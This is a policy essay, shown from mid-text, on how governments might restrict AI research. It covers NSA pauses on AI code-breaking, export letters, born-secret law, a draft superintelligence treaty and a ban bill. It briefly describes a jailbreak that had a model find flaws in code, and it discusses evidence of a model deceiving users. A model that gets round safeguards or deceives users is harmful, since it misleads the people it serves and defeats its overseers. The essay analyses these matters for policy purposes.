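Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. It also could not find out how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule, which the government has rarely applied to theoretical science. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

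Almost everything known about the pauses and proposals comes from leaks, so the details may change. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) traces how The Information, the New York Times, Axios and Reuters each reported part of the story within about a week. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly confirmed only a version of the limit on customers, saying they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

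Without such safeguards, a company gains little by hiding an attack if it sells access to a model that can find the attack again. But the safeguards will probably block some defensive work too, because a university researcher testing a cipher asks a model for much the same help as a criminal does.

### Why mathematics is harder to repair than software

For software, the usual answer to a dangerous discovery is coordinated disclosure, which normally works like this:

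1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the program.
2. The maintainers confirm it, then write and test a fix.
3. The two sides agree on a date for going public, often about three months away, so that the maintainers cannot delay forever.
4. The maintainers release the fix, and the finder publishes the details.

Even this can fail when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software and have limited time to check reports and write fixes.

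A mathematical flaw in an encryption algorithm is harder to deal with at almost every step. The algorithm has no single maintainer to tell, because thousands of companies have built it into their own products. Telling them all would amount to publishing the flaw, so someone has to choose which companies to tell, as the government did when it briefed eight companies.

A weakness in an encryption algorithm also has no simple patch. A software flaw is usually a mistake in implementing a sound design, and a programmer can correct it in a few lines. If the design is unsound, every correct implementation has the weakness, and users must switch to a different algorithm. Both ends of a connection have to support the replacement, which can mean new certificates, new chips and new versions of old equipment. People can be slow to remove even an option they no longer need, and some websites left export-grade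 encryption switched on for fifteen years.

Replacing the encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Suppose a foreign agency records a company's encrypted e-mails in 2025 and learns to break the encryption in 2028. Changing the encryption in 2027 would protect later e-mails but not the recorded ones. Castro (2026) noted in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted material now.

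The December case is easier than most because replacements already exist and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses. A bank can begin installing them without knowing what the weaknesses are, so publishing the details would help it less than usual. But a bank with hundreds of systems has to decide which to replace first, and that is harder without the details.

Replacement algorithms can also have weaknesses, as the lattice papers suggest. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concluded that readiness now depends on being able to swap algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. An organisation that can swap them will also need less secrecy when the next weakness is found, because it can finish the repair sooner.

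### Should the government slow the research or only its publication?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. A good argument for this is that a company does not know which military systems use an algorithm or which foreign agencies may be close to breaking it. A company also has commercial reasons to announce a discovery or to keep it from competitors. The government can warn several rivals at once. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption emergency.

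But the NSA can use a flaw against foreign codes as long as nobody repairs it, so Altman's argument does not show that the agency should decide alone. The government has an internal process for weighing such benefits against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. The controversy damaged confidence in the government's role in setting such standards, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

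The NSA's conduct in 2026 looks better. It urged people to replace the weak cryptography, and it did so sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaws would have had reason to keep quiet.

Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a stronger reason to pause research than to censor papers, because nobody can steal an attack that nobody has found. But a pause would not stop a thief from copying the model and using it to look for attacks. Tighter security around the models, which the companies say they have introduced, addresses both dangers.

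A pause also shrinks the American lead if China can find the attacks without stealing them. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the companies have given up almost two-thirds of their lead in this work. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days refers to the models' general abilities, not their skill at code-breaking.

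In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) supports telling the government and affected companies about a discovery first, especially when they need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because people trust cryptography only after experts have tried hard to break it, and mathematical ideas do not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point about slowing research in their joint statement.

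Her distinction separates the NSA's requests fairly well. A first look at findings affects disclosure, and a pause stops discovery. Clearances would limit both by keeping results within a small group and removing many researchers from the work. The limits on customers are hard to classify because, when a model can find an attack in an afternoon, discovery and disclosure are almost the same thing.

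Another objection is that classification could leave fewer people to do the research. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from other countries could see their own work classified and lose access to it. American companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to get exemptions for them or reserve important projects for Americans. The companies could lose some of their best people just when they need to check older algorithms for further weaknesses.

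Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run, but Britain kept public-key cryptography secret for several years, and IBM and the NSA hid differential cryptanalysis for about sixteen. Secrecy now has to last only until the most important systems have switched to new encryption. That will still take many organisations years, and AI can make rediscovery much faster than it was in the 1970s.

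### How the proposals differ from the scheme of 1981

The NSA last tried to get an early look at civilian cryptography through a voluntary manuscript review designed by the Public Cryptography Study Group. The table compares that review with the 2026 proposals as Reuters described them.

| | Voluntary scheme of 1981 | NSA proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Authors in research areas the NSA names | People in the AI industry and their customers |
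| What the NSA sees | A finished manuscript | Any significant finding |
| Who else sees it then | The journal and its reviewers | Nobody outside the company, if the NSA is first |
| Clearances | None | Required for sensitive work |
| Limits on research | None | Clearances, and limits on what customers can do |
| Reasons for a restriction | Given as far as feasible | None reported |
| Appeal | A committee of five | None reported |
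| Who decides | The author and the journal | Not established |

Some conditions that helped the old scheme still hold. The NSA still has the expertise to judge a finding, and only a few companies have models this capable.

The companies are less free to refuse than professors were in 1981. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, so a company that ignores a request about cryptography may worry about its next release. Xerox was in a similar position over Ralph Merkle's paper in 1989. The government may not need the legal power to impose the clearances if the companies feel obliged to agree to them.

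The old scheme was also public, so researchers knew its terms and George Davida could publish a dissent. The NSA has shown its new proposals only to AI companies, so the cryptographers whose work depends on the outcome have had to respond to press reports.

Under the old scheme, authors could publish without the NSA's consent, so the agency had to reply quickly and explain itself. But the pause continues until somebody ends it, and neither the NSA nor the companies have announced an end date.

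## Which of these models fits AI research?

The NSA could ask for a pause in code-breaking research because it knows the subject and had to persuade only a few companies. Most AI research has no government agency in that position, so lawmakers who want to control it have looked to older rules. The table compares four American models, and its column on voluntary review describes the 1981 cryptography scheme.

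| | Born-secret rule | Voluntary review | Export control | NSDD-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Everyone, as the government reads the law | Authors who choose to take part | Anyone who shares controlled technology with foreigners | Federally funded fundamental research |
| What triggers it | The subject matter | An author sends in a manuscript | An export of a listed item, or a letter from the Commerce Department | A decision to classify |
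| Who decides | Congress sets the category, and officials release information from it | The author and the journal | The Commerce Department | The agency that funds the work |
| Whom doubt favours | Secrecy | Publication | Control, unless the work is published or fundamental research | Publication |
| How long it lasts | Until officials release the information | As long as the author agrees | Until the department lifts the control or grants a licence | Until a set date, which officials can extend |
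| Appeal | A court, if the government sues or prosecutes | An advisory committee of five | Mostly within the department | An interagency panel |

### NSDD-189 and private laboratories

NSDD-189 would change AI research the least, because it covers only federally funded work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. A professor with a federal grant can rely on the directive, but it doesn't protect or restrain OpenAI's researchers.

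Extending NSDD-189 to companies would not help much. Officials could not classify a training method that a company discovered with its own money unless they first brought the company under contract, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with KMS Industries.

As AI companies publish less, more of their work also falls outside the directive's definition of fundamental research, however basic the science is.

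### Who would review the papers?

The cryptography scheme worked in a field that, as Wallerstein reported, published fewer than 100 papers a year. The *AI Index* counted more than 242,000 AI publications in 2023, or about 660 a day, and the number has probably grown since.

The NSA had concerns about two of the first 46 cryptography papers it reviewed. At that rate, reviewers would have to negotiate over more than 10,000 AI papers a year. The real rate would be much lower, because many AI papers only apply known methods to subjects such as medical scans. But even one worrying paper in a thousand would mean nearly five negotiations a week.

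Reviewers could limit themselves to the work most likely to advance the leading models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. That is still far more than the few dozen cryptographers of 1981. Many of these AI researchers also work for companies that put their best results into products without writing a paper, which would leave no manuscript to review.

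The reviewers would also need expertise like the NSA's, but no agency trains leading AI models as part of its normal work. A voluntary scheme is more likely to work in a small specialty where the government does have experts, such as testing whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon.

### The export rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule on AI chips and models, often called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, more than almost any model had used at the time. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

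The second exemption was sensible, because controlling a model achieves little when foreigners can already download a better one. The rule did not cover published papers about training, so a company could have published its whole method without a licence, but it would have needed one to send the finished weights to a customer in India.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

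Thirteen months later the same department imposed a much broader restriction by letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived on June 12, 2026, and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

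The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is the company's account, and the government has not published its reasons.

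According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but they had not used one to cut off all foreigners from a product.

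On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026), and the company began restoring access the next day. A limited group of American partners had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, according to the Russian site SecurityLab.

The order restricted the use of a product and did not stop anyone from publishing a paper. But a similar letter about an unpublished training method could forbid an American researcher from explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office. The company might have to drop the project or reorganise its staff by nationality. It could also escape the ordinary export rules by publishing the method, since they exempt published results, but that is the worst choice if the method is dangerous.

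Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A private letter without detailed reasons fails the first three conditions, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is based on technical facts.

### Could Congress make AI knowledge born secret?

A born-secret rule would cover the private laboratories that NSDD-189 misses, and the nuclear rule may already do so to some extent. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model had combined only public facts. The government made the same argument about Howard Morland's article in *The Progressive*.

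A model's weights could also be Restricted Data. If anyone who downloads the model can extract a bomb design from it, the weights contain the secret, and sharing them may have become illegal as soon as training put the design there. If the company keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret, so the company could lawfully offer the model as an online service even if releasing it for download would be illegal.

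Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that courts would hold developers liable. This is a bold prediction, because no court has made a final ruling that the born-secret rule binds a private citizen. But the uncertainty is itself a problem, because developers cannot check their models against a list of nuclear secrets they are not allowed to see. Large companies can ask officials privately, but smaller ones have no clear procedure. Zhang and Henderson want the government to create one.

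They also question whether controlling information is the right approach once ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. He concluded that the government should guard plutonium better.

A born-secret rule for AI in general would need a much wider category. The 1946 nuclear law covered atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science because, according to Quist, Congress had decided they were largely inseparable. The same approach to AI would cover a large part of computer science, because developers use the same methods to train hacking models and translation software.

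MIRI, which now campaigns against advanced AI, has tried to define a narrower category. In 2025 its staff drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a version of the draft on a website for a book by MIRI's leaders, lists five kinds of restricted research:

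- better methods for creating the most advanced models, if they make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use;
- methods for training models across many locations or on ordinary computers;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

An international agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member countries could not share banned research, and the draft expressly counts publishing and teaching as sharing. The agency could also change the categories, so this rule, unlike the born-secret rule, would depend on officials' decisions.

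The list is narrower than "all data concerning" AI, but still broad. Read literally, its first item includes a technique that only makes a customer-service chatbot cheaper to run. Scher and colleagues accept that the limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but they would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They also call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

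### Is AI enough like nuclear weapons?

The best argument for the nuclear comparison is that leading AI models also depend on something scarce, because companies train them on thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Governments could track those chips much as they track uranium and plutonium. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

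The comparison's most serious weakness for the treaty is that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, far faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has ever fallen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need supervision.

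This is why the draft limits research as well as chips. A leaked bomb design did not produce plutonium, but a leaked training method would directly weaken controls on AI chips. Secrecy is therefore more important for stopping AI development than it was for the bomb, but it is also harder, because many more people work on AI and companies can profit from their discoveries.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misleading AI policymakers. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model usually does harm after its release, when some of its many users misuse it. But she accepts the comparison as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

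The analogy can also support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons instead wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI companies to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" to argue that disclosure rules will not protect them from Chinese spies and saboteurs. That is a good reason to guard model weights and buildings, but not to ban papers.

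Officials have used the nuclear comparison without always proposing nuclear-style rules. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described advanced AI's abilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). A July report on SecurityLab emphasized the remark and said Ratcliffe supported tight control because rivals might steal American models. It did not say he planned to put AI under nuclear secrecy law.

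The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. Under the bill, according to their summary, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty".

According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill's main prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to automate AI research. The prohibition does not mention publishing, so scientists could apparently still publish a paper on how to build such a system. They could hardly publish its weights, though, because everyone who downloaded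 them would possess a banned system.

The bill might also discourage safety research. If a company found that its model had a banned trait, publishing the evidence could mean confessing to a crime, and the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An outside group that kept a copy of the model for testing could break the law too. The sponsors want a new federal agency to monitor models for dangerous abilities. Its monitoring could replace some of this testing, but outsiders would then depend on the agency to tell them what it found.

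### Would a publication ban survive in court?

A law that made AI research secret would be a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, favours secrecy for dangerous research but considers the limits on prior restraints the largest legal obstacle to it. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

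The government could probably show that the damage would be irreparable, because nobody can take back a published method. It would have more trouble showing that the threat was direct and immediate. Before a paper on cheaper training could cause a catastrophe, someone would have to use it to build a dangerous model, and then misuse the model or lose control of it. Each step takes time, and the government might be able to intervene before the next.

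In the *Progressive* case, Judge Robert Warren allowed the enormous harm a hydrogen bomb could do to make up for a similar gap. Government lawyers could make the same argument about AI. They might cite a 2023 survey, mentioned by Scher and colleagues, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the survey measured opinions about a future technology, and a judge might not accept it as evidence that a particular paper was an immediate threat.

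What counts as speech is also unclear. A paper in English does, and the Sixth Circuit held in Peter Junger's case that source code does too. Model weights are harder to classify. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, so they resemble object code, on which the judges in Daniel Bernstein's case took no position. But researchers share weights so that colleagues can check and extend their work, much as programmers share source code.

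Congress could more easily defend a law under the First Amendment if it regulated what people build rather than what they say. A ban on training models above a certain size restricts conduct, even though it also prevents scientists from learning what such a model would do, whereas a ban on discussing the results restricts speech. Imposing the speech ban by treaty would not avoid the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

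The government can avoid much of the difficulty by getting researchers to agree to secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but published a book without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and took away his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The security clearances that the NSA has proposed for AI cryptography could work similarly. If companies reserved such work for people with clearances, the government might be able to control publication without proving an immediate threat.

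### Five results

Five examples show how the different rules would work in practice. Suppose an American company funds the research behind each result itself and wants to publish it. The Corson panel of 1982 would have left research unrestricted unless it met all four of the panel's criteria. The table applies those criteria with China in place of the Soviet Union.

| Result | Fast-moving technology? | Military use? | Significant gain for China soon? | No other unprotected source? |
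|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method that makes training ten times cheaper | Yes | Yes | Probably | Until someone rediscovers it |
| The weights of a leading model | Yes | Yes | Probably | Until a similar model is available |
| A protocol for testing biological misuse | Yes | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
| An interpretability method | Yes | Not directly | No | No |
| Evidence that a deployed model deceives users | Yes | Not directly | No | No |

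Only the training method and the weights could meet all four criteria, and only for a time. Several of the other models of control would treat all five results nearly alike. If Congress applied the Atomic Energy Act's phrase "all data concerning" to advanced AI models, all five would be secret. The ordinary export rules would exempt all five once the company published them. NSDD-189 would not apply to any of them, though it would leave all five open if a university had produced them with an unclassified federal grant.

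**A method that cut training compute tenfold** would equal about two years of ordinary progress at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and would save more than the transformer did (an estimated 7.2-fold). China would gain a great deal, because American export rules limit its supply of chips. The method could also undermine the draft treaty. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. With the new method, they could train an equally capable model in about six months.

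The models differ most on this result. The treaty would restrict the research itself, while a voluntary reviewer could only ask the company to delay the paper. Delay would also do some harm, because universities and safety researchers who cannot afford much computing would benefit from cheaper training. The Corson criteria would allow control while the company was the only source. It might not remain the only source for long, since DeepSeek took only about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

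A company can withhold a model's weights and still publish the science behind them, so controlling weights hinders other researchers less than suppressing a method would. The Corson criteria and the export rule of January 2025 both support control while the model is clearly ahead of anything people can download. In December 2026 that lead was about three months. If the company released the weights to everyone, the export rules would exempt them, but nuclear law would treat the release as the most serious possible breach if the weights contained a bomb design.

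**A protocol for testing biological misuse.** The Corson criteria fail here for the same reason as in the bird flu case. A government with a weapons programme already employs experts, so the protocol would give it little military advantage. The danger comes from a terrorist who might use the test questions and model answers as a guide. Voluntary review suits the protocol because few groups write such tests and specialists can judge them. The company could publish its method and the models' scores but show the questions only to trusted testers, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. However, sharing controlled details privately with foreign testers might require an export licence.

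The Corson criteria favour publishing an interpretability method, because it has no direct military use and researchers in several countries could develop it. The draft treaty would not restrict the method unless it also made models more capable or efficient. That exception is hard to apply, because nobody may know whether a method does this until later. Research on induction heads, for example, later helped scientists design the H3 model. A reviewer could reasonably clear the paper and reconsider only if the authors had already used the method to improve a model.

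**Evidence of deception.** Users need evidence that a model deceives people so they can decide whether to trust it, and they can stop relying on it before the company has a fix. A short delay would make sense only if the details also helped someone attack the system. The government would struggle to justify a ban in court, because publishing the evidence reduces the danger. Yet a born-secret law worded like the Atomic Energy Act could keep the evidence secret, just as Mary Cheh warned that the Act could hide evidence of unsafe reactors. The export order of June 2026 also gives companies a reason to keep quiet if they find their models deceiving people, because it took two models away from every customer after a report of one jailbreak.
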